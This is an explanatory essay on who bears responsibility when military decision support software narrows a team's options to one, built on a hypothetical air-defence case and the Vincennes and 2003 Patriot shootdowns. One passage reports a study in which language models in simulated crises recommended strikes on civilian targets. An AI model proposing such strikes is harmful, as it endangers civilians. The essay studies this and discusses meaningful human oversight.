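# Whose decision is it when automation leaves a tactical team one acceptable option?

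## What does it mean for automation to leave a team one acceptable option?

A human-machine team consists of people and software that divide the sensing, analysis, choosing and acting in one task. Armed forces rely on such teams to process intelligence, find targets and defend bases. Many of these teams use a decision support system, which is software that presents assessments or recommendations but leaves the final choice to a person. The earliest such systems, from the 1970s, used decision trees that engineers wrote by hand. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) explains that newer ones learn patterns from large amounts of data and can generate, evaluate and rank courses of action for a commander.

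Sometimes the ranking leaves only one course of action that looks acceptable, and a person approves it. If the result is bad, people disagree about whether the decision belonged to the person or to the machine. They disagree partly because they treat different situations as the same, even though the alternatives can be eliminated for very different reasons. A hypothetical case helps distinguish these situations by varying the reason while keeping the outcome the same.

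### One death, four versions

A three-person team defending a base has 20 seconds to deal with an approaching aircraft. An automated system lists three options: "engage" (fire on the aircraft), "warn" (call it by radio and wait for an answer) and "hold" (do not fire). It marks "warn" and "hold" unacceptable. Waiting for an answer would use up the 20 seconds, so choosing "warn" in practice also means not firing. The weapon fires only if the team leader approves. The leader approves, and the weapon kills the pilot, who is a civilian.

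In four versions of the case, a recommendation appears on the screen, a person approves it, and someone dies. The versions differ in how the other options were closed off.

- In version 1 the facts closed them. All the evidence that anyone had pointed to an attack.
- In version 2 hidden evidence closed them. The pilot had filed a flight plan and the plan had reached the system, but a software filter kept it off the display.
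- In version 3 the cost of refusing closed them. The flight plan was on the display, but the team's orders allowed the leader to hold fire only with a superior's consent, and nobody could get that consent in time.
- In version 4 nothing closed them. The plan was on the display and the leader was free to hold, but approved after two seconds without looking at it.

Option narrowing is any reduction in the options that a person sees or regards as acceptable, whether or not software causes it. In version 1, an officer with binoculars and a paper checklist might well have reached the same conclusion. In version 3, a person wrote the order that ruled out holding fire, and that order would bind a team with no computer. In version 4, the software recommended one option, and the leader completed the narrowing by not reading the screen. Strictly, "automation left the team one acceptable option" describes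 only version 2 well.

### The stages and levels of automation

Engineers have two standard ways of describing how much of a task a machine does. One divides the task into stages. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four stages that can be automated: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out.

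In the base-defence case, software works at every stage. Sensors and data feeds pick up the aircraft, and a program sorts the incoming data. Other software estimates what the aircraft is and what it intends. The system then compares the three options and marks two of them unacceptable. The leader is needed only to approve the selected action, after which the system fires the weapon.

An investigator would look for the problem in a different place in each version. In version 2, the flight plan disappeared early, while software was sorting the incoming data without the leader's involvement. In version 3, the problem arose during action selection, where the order about consent removed "hold". In version 4, it arose during approval. In version 1, every stage may have worked as well as the available data allowed. Parasuraman and colleagues also observed that automation changes what people do as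 well as replacing some of it. Here the leader checks a conclusion that software has already drawn, instead of watching the sky and reasoning from what is there.

The other description is a scale that Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on the remote control of undersea vehicles. According to O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular notion of the time that a system was either automated or not. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) reproduces the scale in its usual condensed form, whose ten levels run roughly as follows.

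| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Lays out all the options |
| 3 | Cuts the options down to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation once a person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless a person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports to a person |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if a person asks |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if its own rules call for a report |
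| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to any person |

The running case has elements of several levels. Listing "engage", "warn" and "hold" is level 2. If the system had ruled out only "warn", it would have narrowed the choice to a few options, which is level 3. Marking both "warn" and "hold" unacceptable amounts to recommending "engage", which is level 4. Because the weapon then fires when the leader approves, the arrangement as a whole is at level 5.

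Military writers more often use the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop." A person is in the loop if the system acts only when that person approves, and on the loop if the system acts unless that person stops it. The leader in the running case is in the loop. If the weapon had been set to fire after the 20 seconds unless the leader intervened, the leader would have been on the loop and the system at level 6. The Pentagon bases its own categories mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes. "In the loop" corresponds roughly to semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to operator-supervised autonomous weapons, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

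All four versions are at level 5, and the leader is in the loop in all four. The scale doesn't distinguish between them because, as Cummings describes it, it is a scale of authority, concerned with who may make the final decision and much less with how person and computer work together. This is a serious limitation if the aim is to find out whose decision it was, since the leader had the same authority in every version but what the leader could know and the consequences of refusing varied.

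Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, raised two objections that apply to this case. The first is that the title of the 1978 table limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", but later researchers applied it to whole activities involving teams of people and machines. Shooting down the aircraft took several steps. Somebody set the filter, software classified the aircraft, somebody wrote the order about consent, and the leader approved. Level 5 describes only the leader's approval.

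Johnson and colleagues also object to the order of the levels. The scale ranks fetching options below selecting one because fetching looks like a lesser job. They ask who holds the power if whoever fetches the options can also filter them, and the person receiving them has no other way to learn what the options are. This is close to version 2, except that the filter there removed a piece of evidence, the flight plan, and left the list of options alone. Without the flight plan, two of the three options looked indefensible, and the effect on the leader was much the same as if the system had deleted them.

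Rating each stage separately solves part of the problem. Cummings notes that Parasuraman and colleagues applied the same ten levels to perceiving and thinking as well as to deciding and acting. Version 2 then gets two quite different ratings, which a single figure for the whole system would hide. Firing the weapon is at level 5, because it requires approval. Supplying information is nearer level 8 or 9, because the leader would have learned of the flight plan only by asking for it, or only if the filter's rules had let it through. Versions 1, 3 and 4 are still rated alike, because they differ in the evidence that existed, the team's orders and the leader's conduct, none of which a rating of the software covers.

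Blaming Sheridan and Verplank for this would be unfair, because their 1978 report never offered the levels as guidance for designing systems, and Sheridan later expressed some surprise at how seriously people had taken them. The levels are still useful for stating what kind of approval a system requires.

### Possible, shown and acceptable

People who say "there was only one option" may mean that only one was possible, that only one was shown to them, or that only one was acceptable. These are separate claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

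More than one option was possible in every version, because the leader could have withheld approval and the weapon would not have fired. "Engage" would have been the only possible outcome only if the system had removed the leader's control over the outcome, for instance by firing whatever the leader did.

The system also listed more than one option on the screen, but it presented only one as acceptable, and that is probably what matters when someone has 20 seconds. A different design might have displayed "engage" alone, beside a button for approving it, or all three options without a verdict. The same actions would be possible under each design.

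It is harder to say whether only one option was acceptable. An option is acceptable if the team could take it without breaking its orders, the law or its duty to protect. The claim therefore depends on a standard and on the evidence to which someone applies it. A label on a screen reflects the standard that people built into the software and the data that the software used, so it can be wrong if either is wrong.

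In version 1, the label was right on all the evidence that existed at the time, even though the aircraft turned out to be harmless. A team that held fire would have left the base open to what everyone had reason to think was an attack. In version 2, "engage" was the only acceptable option given what was on the display, but "hold" was at least defensible given the information the system held. An inquiry that considers only whether the leader acted reasonably on the display will correctly clear the leader, but may never examine the filter.

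In version 3, the standards conflict. Orders ruled out holding fire without consent, but the flight plan gave the leader a reason to think that the aircraft was civilian and that firing on it might be unlawful. A flight plan isn't proof, since an attacker could file one too. But if firing was in fact unlawful, the team had no acceptable option, and the label wrongly marked "engage" as acceptable. In version 4, at least two options were acceptable, given what the leader could have read in the remaining 18 seconds.

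### What "responsible" can mean

The question of who was responsible for the pilot's death needs similar care, because the word has several senses.

Role responsibility consists of the duties assigned to a person, for which that person must answer. The leader has it in every version because the weapon needs the leader's approval. Whoever was assigned to decide what the filter removed also has it, as does whoever was assigned to make sure that a superior was within reach.

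Causal responsibility is how much a person or system contributed to what happened. The leader's approval was necessary for the death in every version, but that does not make the leader's contribution equally large in each. In version 1, any competent replacement would also have approved. In version 4, a competent replacement would probably have read the plan and held fire, so it mattered a great deal who the leader was. Measures of the human share of responsibility rely on comparisons like these.

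Moral responsibility means deserving praise or blame for an action. Legal responsibility means being liable under the law to be punished or to pay compensation. One can exist without the other: a court may find no offence where most people see a fault, and a state may owe compensation for a death that nobody deserves blame for. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone entitled to ask, and to bear the consequences. The leader in version 1 has a lot to explain but may not deserve any blame.

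A responsibility gap is a harm for which someone should be responsible but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. Version 2 is the most likely to contain one. The leader did not know about the flight plan. The engineer who designed the filter may have had a sound reason for it, such as keeping hundreds of irrelevant flights off a small screen, and it makes little sense to blame software. It may still turn out that someone tested the filter carelessly, in which case that person is responsible, however hard they are to identify, and there is no gap. Version 1 is a weaker candidate than it looks. If everyone acted well on all the available evidence, it is not obvious that anyone should be responsible, and the death may be a terrible accident.

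A UK government paper of May 2024 places decisions on a continuum from purely human to purely machine, and concedes that it is unclear who takes responsibility when an AI model's errors cause harm. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, is more firmly worded, repeating a principle that personnel remain responsible for the development, deployment and use of AI. That principle assigns role responsibility but leaves open how much any one of those people contributed to a particular death, or deserves blame for it.

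### "A human made the final decision"

Officials usually answer worries about automated targeting by saying that a human makes the final decision. In March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, who was commanding US forces in the war against Iran, said that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, 2026).

The statement excludes weapons at level 6 and above, which can fire without anyone's approval, and it means that a person has role responsibility for every shot. But it is equally true in all four versions, whether the leader weighed everything there was to weigh, was not shown the flight plan by the system, would have had to disobey orders, or did not look. If those four leaders stand in different positions, knowing who approved the shot is not enough to distinguish them.

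Cooper added that AI tools can do in seconds work that once took hours or days. This speed is a military advantage, but it also leaves people less time to find mistakes. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* relays a warning from Nilza Amaral, of the London think tank Chatham House, that people may rely too heavily on such systems and fail to check their recommendations. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence or to miss what the system did not flag. Wood and colleagues add that the way a system frames and presents a recommendation can dispose people to accept it even when the decision is entirely theirs. They consider this more serious in software that nominates targets than in software that only processes intelligence, because target nomination lets a person offload the choice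 of who might be killed.

Automation bias may explain version 4, in which the contrary evidence was on the screen. But approving in two seconds could also result from tiredness or carelessness, and the record of the approval alone would not show which. Automation bias does not explain version 2, because that leader had no contrary evidence to disregard. Training the leader to be more sceptical would have helped only if the system let the leader retrieve what the filter had removed.

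Critics of the official formula often propose a stricter test, meaningful human control, which requires that people have enough information, time and power to determine what a system does, beyond formally approving it. This test identifies two of the cases in which approval meant little, because the leader of version 2 lacked information and the leader of version 3 lacked power. The leader of version 4 had both but used two of the 20 seconds available, which shows that a person can have meaningful control and fail to exercise it. The test sets no minimum time for a decision, and much of the practical disagreement is about how many seconds are enough.

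A 2026 scenario on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, shows how hard this question is to settle. A commander has 90 seconds to authorise a strike. An allied intelligence cell whose members the commander has never met has spent sixteen hours building the case for the target. The software reports a confidence of 0.94, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to give advice. The commander questions both the legal officer and the allied cell, authorises the strike, and nothing goes wrong. For the next six months, the commander wonders what standard applied. By The Cove's count, 42 states backed "meaningful human control" in a joint statement to a United Nations expert group in September 2025. Australia was not among them, and its allies use looser wording. Britain's military rules call for "appropriate human oversight", and the United States requires "appropriate levels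 of human judgment over the use of force".

The American phrase comes from Directive 3000.09, and the word "appropriate" leaves open how much judgment is required. Some of the detailed provisions are more demanding. The U.S. Department of Defense requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand and that makes clear which actions fall to them and which to the system. It also calls for data sources that the relevant personnel can inspect and audit, and the filter in version 2 would be hard to reconcile with that provision.

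These provisions may not help much in a case like this one, for two reasons. First, the directive requires three senior officials to approve certain weapons before development and again before fielding, but not semi-autonomous ones, so the system in the running case would skip that review. A version that fired unless the leader stopped it might skip it too, under an exception for operator-supervised systems that defend bases against sudden attacks, although the exception covers only "materiel targets" and a piloted aircraft does not clearly fit that description. Second, the directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons, so it would seem not to cover the filter at all if the filter belonged to a separate intelligence platform that only fed the weapon's display.

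The directive's wording may also change. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update to it. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to ask the Secretary of Defense what safeguards would apply if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

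## How does the way information is presented reduce the options to one?

By the time a recommendation reaches the person who must approve it, other people have already made choices that affect how many options look acceptable. They have chosen the sensors, decided what to leave off the display, and set the score at which an aircraft counts as hostile. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, Arthur Holland Michel's report for the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes many of these choices in military decision support systems. Any of them can take away something the operator needed to choose differently, often without the operator noticing.

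### What the sensors collect and the filter removes

The options can narrow before any software analyses the data, because every sensor misses some things. A sensor that cannot detect hidden objects cannot show that none are there. In an example from the ICRC report that is close to the running case, a recognition system that ignores transponder signals, by which aircraft identify themselves, may be too incomplete to justify shooting down an approaching aircraft. Its operator sees an unidentified aircraft where another display might show an airliner. The designer usually sets this limit by choosing the inputs, but a data supplier can have the same effect by delivering faulty records, as can an enemy by broadcasting false signals.

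Armed forces collect far more data than people can read, so some filtering is unavoidable. A system might display only the vehicles whose behaviour matches a pattern deemed relevant, or replace a stack of intelligence reports with one summary. The operator cannot see what the filter left out and may not know it existed. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI in organisations, similarly points out that a summary makes a mass of material readable for managers but also shapes what reaches them when they decide.

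Where the discarded data went affects whether anyone can recover it. In version 2 the flight plan had reached the system, so a leader with enough time and a suitable menu could in principle have called it up. But some remote sensors send back only the parts of a feed that their software flags, partly to save bandwidth. If the sensor does not store the rest, nobody at the base can recover it.

Designers write most filtering rules, but operators also filter information when they hide civilian traffic to tidy a crowded screen. A missing file can do as much damage as a bad rule. Before an American aircraft attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, personnel had failed to load a list of protected sites into its guidance system. According to the ICRC report, this contributed to the misidentification of the hospital as a Taliban compound.

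### The score at which an aircraft becomes "hostile"

Software estimates hostility from sensor measurements such as speed and heading, and somebody has to decide how high the estimate must be before the display shows the word "hostile".

Suppose the software estimates a 70 per cent probability that the approaching aircraft is attacking. The team's orders require it to engage hostile aircraft and forbid it to fire on unknown ones. Under one setting, the display shows "hostile" for any estimate of 60 per cent or more, so the team must engage. Under another, it shows "hostile" only from 80 per cent and "unknown" between 20 and 80, so the team must not fire.

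| | Threshold at 60 per cent | Threshold at 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 70 per cent | 70 per cent |
| Label on the display | Hostile | Unknown |
| "Engage" | Acceptable | Against orders |
| "Warn" and "hold" | Against orders | Acceptable |

The aircraft, sensor data and estimate are the same in both columns, but changing one number in the settings reverses which options are acceptable.

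If the display shows only the label, the leader cannot tell an estimate of 61 per cent from one of 99 per cent. If the estimates are well calibrated, 30 of every 100 aircraft given a 70 per cent chance of attacking are not attacking, but the lower threshold would mark all 100 as hostile.

A threshold also implies a judgment about which mistake is worse, even if nobody intended one. Let *p* be the probability of an attack, *A* the harm of letting an attack through, and *C* the harm of shooting down a harmless aircraft. The expected harm is *p* × *A* for holding fire and (1 − *p*) × *C* for firing, so firing is less harmful when *p* is greater than *C* ÷ (*A* + *C*). A threshold of 60 per cent therefore implies that *C* is one and a half times *A*, and a threshold of 80 per cent implies that *C* is four times *A*. This simplified calculation assumes that shots always hit and leaves out the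 "warn" option. A commander should decide how bad it is to kill a harmless pilot compared with losing part of a base, but in practice an engineer may have decided it by filling in a default value.

The threshold can change. The ICRC report anticipates tools that adjust it according to the time of day or how close friendly forces are. This could be sensible, but an operator who learned in the morning what "hostile" means on a display may be wrong about it by the evening.

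The estimate can also be wrong, and no threshold can correct it. Holland Michel shows how small differences in data collection can cause errors with the example of a US Air Force targeting program that seemed to succeed about 90 per cent of the time, when the true figure was nearer 25. He also cites SKYNET, an American system that used location and phone records to estimate who belonged to Al Qaeda. It gave a well-known journalist a higher probability than many actual members. The fault lay in the assumption that people who go where militants go are probably militants themselves, so a threshold strict enough to exclude the journalist would also have missed those members.

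### Ranking and hiding the alternatives

Once the software has labelled the aircraft, it can compare responses. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, separates systems that help people see a situation from those that suggest courses of action. The second kind changes the set of choices that a commander considers.

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single number, ε (epsilon), can control how far a system narrows a person's options. A program scores every action and rescales the scores so that the best action gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The person may then choose only among actions whose scores are within ε of the best. The full version also gives lower-ranked actions a small random boost, which makes it easier to search for the best value of ε.

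Suppose the system in the running case scores "engage" at 1, "warn" at 0.6 and "hold" at 0. With a margin of 1, the leader can choose any of the three. With a margin of 0.5, the leader can choose "engage" or "warn", because "warn" is only 0.4 below the top score. With a margin of 0.3, only "engage" is left, although the scores haven't changed. Straitouri and colleagues describe a person who receives only the top-ranked action as having no agency.

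Narrowing the options can also help. In one study, 1,600 people played a game in which a fire spreads across a ten-by-ten grid of forest and the player puts out one burning tile at a time. The system faded the tiles it would not let the player choose. With a margin of about 0.1, which is quite restrictive, players did about 30 per cent better than players without help and about 2 per cent better than the AI alone.

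This is good evidence against treating every narrowing as a loss, but the game was unusually well suited to narrowing. Everyone agreed on the goal of saving as much forest as possible, and the researchers could look for the margin that gave the best average result. Military goals conflict. In an example from the ICRC report, a planning tool set to favour speed above everything will rank the options badly if there are civilians nearby. A margin that works best on average may also remove the right action in a particular case. Straitouri and colleagues used one margin for every situation in the game, and they accept that high-stakes uses would have to account for safety.

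The players could at least see the faded tiles. If a system hides the options it rejects, the operator also loses the chance to notice a mistaken rejection. The designer normally decides how many options to offer and whether the others remain visible.

Whoever buys the software also influences the options. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises with three language models, since replaced by newer ones. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. We can infer little about current models from those figures, but they show that a commander's list of suggestions can depend on a purchasing decision made long before the crisis. *Behavioural feasible set* notes that software can also lengthen the list by proposing actions that people would not have had time to find. In the running case, a fourth option, such as sending another aircraft to take a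 look, might have been more useful than any ranking of the first three.

### Wording, colour and buttons

Two displays can offer the same options and still encourage different choices. For example, "70 per cent chance of attack" and "30 per cent chance that this aircraft is harmless" express the same estimate. Drinkall cites psychological studies in which describing outcomes as gains or losses changed what people chose, and warns that language models may make recommendations more persuasive because they write fluent justifications. The worry is reasonable, but Drinkall's experiment tested models, not officers, so we cannot tell from it how large the effect would be in a command post.

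Colour can hide differences in certainty. If a display turns every aircraft red once its estimated chance of being hostile passes 60 per cent, a doubtful aircraft looks the same as a near-certain attacker. If one press approves "engage", while "hold" means opening a menu and typing a reason, the leader can still do either, but holding takes longer. Interface designers make most of these decisions, often for good reasons, since red attracts attention and a large button is easier to hit under stress. The danger is that the layout affects who gets shot, but designers may treat it as a matter of convenience.

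### The time left

"Warn" fails in the running case only because an answer would take too long. If the alert had come 30 seconds earlier, the leader could have called the pilot and waited for a reply. The time available depends partly on the aircraft's speed and partly on the rule for raising an alert. A system that alerts only when its estimate reaches 60 per cent will usually do so later than one that alerts at 30 per cent. The designer who chose the higher figure to avoid false alarms may have removed "warn" as an option without considering it.

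A road accident shows how much time such a rule can use up. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road. Citing the official investigation, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) report in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* that the software first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision. It spent the next 4.1 seconds assigning the pedestrian to one wrong category after another. The backup driver got the first warning 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver had been looking down for about six seconds and might well have missed an earlier warning too. But even an attentive driver can do almost nothing when a warning leaves roughly one human reaction time.

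The pace commanders demand also affects the time available. The ICRC report points out that forecasts of much faster targeting assume people will need no extra time to check the output of a more complicated system, which seems optimistic. The ICRC notes that slowing down, which soldiers call "tactical patience", is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties.

### The cost of refusing

In version 3, the leader had the relevant information, but refusing meant disobeying an order. Commanders usually set this kind of consequence for refusing, and better sensors or a clearer screen would not remove it.

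Smaller deterrents can also push an operator toward the recommended option. A unit may require a written explanation from anyone who rejects a recommendation but not from anyone who accepts it. An operator may also expect much more blame for a successful attack on the base than for a mistaken shot that the system had recommended. The display can make these deterrents more or less prominent. For example, an operator would be more reluctant to press a button marked "hold (breach of orders)" than one marked "hold", even though both do the same thing.

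### Why checking the same data adds little

People check a machine's output to catch its mistakes. How many they catch depends largely on whether their own mistakes have the same causes as the machine's.

Suppose the software wrongly flags 10 of every 100 harmless aircraft as hostile, and a leader working from separate information would also be wrong about 10 of every 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about only one harmless aircraft in 100 (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). But if both are wrong because the same flight plans are missing, they will be wrong about the same 10 aircraft, and the leader's approval will not prevent any of the software's errors.

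This is the problem in version 2. The leader could have studied the screen for all 20 seconds and still approved, since everything on it supported an attack. A person looking at the same data can catch some errors, such as a calculation that makes no sense, and may know things that were never in the data, for example that trainee pilots often stray into the area. In the wildfire game, the players worked from the same map as the AI and improved on its result by about 2 per cent, which gives a rough idea of how much a person can add. Straitouri and colleagues think the case for combining people and machines is particularly strong when the person has information the machine lacks, as a doctor does after talking to a patient. The ICRC therefore recommends systems whose output users can check against another source.

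Combining several steps in one program makes checking harder still. Holland Michel describes systems that would detect a target, work out its role, simulate several attacks and select a plan before anyone sees a result. People used to take part in each step and could notice errors there. When one program does them all, the operator can decide only whether to trust it. That decision gets harder as the program takes on more steps, because the operator would have to know about every assumption made along the way.

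### Human oversight as a computation

Chiodo and colleagues have proposed a precise way to describe how much a person can affect such a system, borrowed from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems step-by-step procedures can solve. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, send a query to an outside source called an oracle, and continue with the answer. One problem reduces to another if a program could solve the first by consulting an oracle for the second. In this scheme, the person in the loop is the oracle. The person has to supply answers that the program cannot work out by itself, but need not be wise or consistent.

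The classification depends on how many "real" queries the program makes. A query is real if different answers lead to different sets of possible results. Being able to stop the program does not count, because a stopped program produces no result. This gives three classes, which the researchers illustrate with software that plans a car journey.

- **Trivial monitoring** involves no real queries. The planner offers one route, and the driver takes it or leaves it. In mathematical terms the program computes a total function, meaning that it produces a result for every input without needing the person. The typical failures are fatigue, automation bias, and a lack of the courage or authority to stop the machine. Faults in the software may also pass unchecked.
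- **Endpoint action** involves exactly one real query, at the end, and the answer is the result. The planner offers several routes and the driver picks one. This corresponds to a many-one reduction. Everything depends on a single moment, so an incomplete display, a personal bias or too little time can spoil the decision, with no later step at which to correct it.
- **Involved interaction** allows many real queries, with no fixed limit. The driver mentions wanting to visit a sibling, the planner asks when and with whom, and it may end up suggesting the train. This corresponds to a Turing reduction. People may tire or lose track of who is supposed to do what, and a long exchange can look like real involvement while changing very little.

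By the definitions above, the running case is trivial monitoring in all four versions. It looks like an endpoint action because the screen lists three options, but the system has already selected "engage", and the leader can only approve it or not. Approval fires the weapon, and anything else stops the process. If the leader could select "warn" and have the system issue the warning and reassess the aircraft, the query would be real, but with only 20 seconds available, this would make little practical difference.

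Such slippage has already come up in court. Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, a person nominally acted at the end of the process, but as Chiodo and colleagues read the judgment, the courts treated this as trivial monitoring.

The word "trivial" is misleading outside mathematics, because refusing would have saved the pilot's life, and the researchers call the power to stop a machine a crucial safety role. But the label does reflect that the leader had no way to correct the system. In version 4, a leader who had read the flight plan could have blocked the shot but could not have entered the plan as evidence and asked for a new assessment.

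Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction where possible, since every real query reveals something about what the program is doing and gives the person a chance to intervene. It can also make a large choice manageable, because twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish more than a million options, too many to read as a list. But when person and machine have passed the work back and forth many times, it is hard to say whose contribution decided the outcome. The researchers regard this trade-off between explaining a result and assigning responsibility for it as unavoidable. They drew their list of failures from ethics consultations with more than 25 AI start-ups and compared their findings with published research, so the list shows what can go wrong but not how often.

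### Working within machine-curated options

Each of the three classes describes one arrangement. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), a two-part essay published by the US National Defense University, uses a five-level model to describe what happens to the human role as armed forces give their systems more autonomy.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns, recommends | Decides directly |
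| 2. Advisory | Prioritises options and shapes courses of action | Decides, relying on the system |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks | Oversees and can intervene |
| 4. Conditional | Selects and acts within set missions | Exercises authority earlier, through design and authorisation |
| 5. High autonomy | Adapts and directs its own actions | Sets strategy, away from the moment of action |

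On this account, human judgment moves to an earlier point as autonomy increases, rather than disappearing. At the middle levels, the system shapes the decision before operators begin to think about it, because they work within what Annett and Giordano call "machine-curated options". The running case best fits level 2, whose listed risks include a narrower set of choices and early bias. The system also carries out the shot, which is a feature of level 3.

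Annett and Giordano argue that risk rises when human engagement weakens, and not simply because autonomy increases. Versions 1 and 4 illustrate this, because the system had the same autonomy in both and only the leader of version 4 failed to engage. Versions 2 and 3 fit the argument less well, because closer attention would not have helped the leader in either. They also assert that early intelligence systems narrow the options people perceive before any human review takes place. They give no measurements, so the essay suggests where to look for this narrowing but doesn't establish how often it happens.

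Its most useful addition is that commanders may judge the effects of a strike through the same data systems that led them to order it, in which case they infer the outcome instead of observing it. If the team in version 2 reviewed the engagement on its own display, the flight plan would still be missing. The team would record that it had destroyed a hostile aircraft, and whoever set the filter would have no reason to change it.

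## What happened when teams acted on what the system showed them?

If a system keeps recordings, investigators can find mistakes that a team's own review would miss, because they can compare what each screen showed with what people said and did. The US Navy had such recordings when one of its ships shot down an airliner in 1988.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and the Iranian air force. The ship's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. About seven minutes after take-off, they shot it down with two missiles, killing some 290 people.

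The Vincennes used Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and shows their course, speed and altitude on operators' consoles. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Analysts found large differences between the Aegis recordings and the crew's accounts.

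| | What the crew reported | What Aegis recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | A military code that Iranian F-14s used | No military code |
| Altitude around the time of firing | 7,800 feet, descending | About 12,400 feet, climbing |
| Speed | 445 knots | About 380 knots |

The petty officer who coordinated tactical information reported over the ship's internal circuit that the altitude was falling, and was shouting by the end, although the console at that position would have shown it rising. The captain's air warfare adviser passed the reports on without checking the console in front of him. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment" as an explanation, in which people who are sure of what is happening unconsciously distort new information to fit their belief.

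The equipment did contribute to the error, however. The F-14 identification came from a separate indicator that an operator had to adjust by hand. The operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas but didn't adjust the indicator for almost 90 seconds, so it kept picking up signals from around the airfield. A military aircraft on the ground there probably sent the code that led to the F-14 identification. The large screens that the captain relied on could not show altitude in real time. A standing instruction in the Gulf to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy" also made the airliner a presumed threat before anyone had assessed it.

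Some of the people nearby had doubts. One officer jumped up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Captain Will Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. The crew had airline timetables, but the flight was late and did not match them. About 18 miles away, the captain of USS Sides saw an altitude of 11,000 feet and judged the aircraft harmless. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Tragedy Without Blame* emphasized that another ship had read the same information correctly. The comparison is a little unfair to the Vincennes, because the airliner was flying towards it but was due to pass Sides at a distance.

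Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. For much of that time he was also dealing with the gunboats and a jammed gun. He told his superior that he intended to fire at 20 nautical miles, and the superior agreed on condition that the ship warned the aircraft first. The superior had no time to verify the Vincennes's report, so his approval depended on the same mistaken identification. Rogers then let the aircraft come well inside 20 miles, partly because the ship had detected no radar emissions from it. The aircraft did not answer the warnings, and the reports of a descent began only 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire.

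Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that Rogers might not have fired if it had been his only source of information. The officers trusted their colleagues' reports over the system's data, which is close to the opposite of automation bias. Fogarty found no negligence. The two senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching from a military airfield during a gunfight and ignoring warnings. Crowe also recommended redesigning the displays so that a captain could pick out the crucial information, including whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

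The wrong speed and altitude may instead have come from another aircraft. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner as number 4474, then switched to 4131, the number Sides was using. According to Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*, Rogers asked about 4474 after the system had reassigned that number to a US Navy jet, which was descending at 450 knots over the Gulf of Oman. The source is weak, but the official timeline gives it some support. About three minutes before the shot, a British ship reported a friendly aircraft over the Gulf of Oman as 4474, and an operator on the Vincennes selected that track for five seconds when its speed was 448 knots. The inquiry ruled out two aircraft sharing the number 4131, but that does not fully address the possible confusion over 4474. If this explanation is right, the numbering system deserves more of the blame, and the crew deserve less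 for misreading their displays.

### The Patriot losses, 2003

The crew of the Vincennes misread accurate data, but a US Army Patriot air-defence crew in the Iraq war accepted an incorrect classification on its screen. On the night of 22 March 2003, the Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both people on board.

According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the radar display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The software identified such missiles by their flight path and by the lack of a reply to an electronic identification signal. Its criteria covered the many types available worldwide and were so broad that a Tornado descending to land could meet them. The British board of inquiry thought the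 criteria should have reflected the threat from Iraq in particular.

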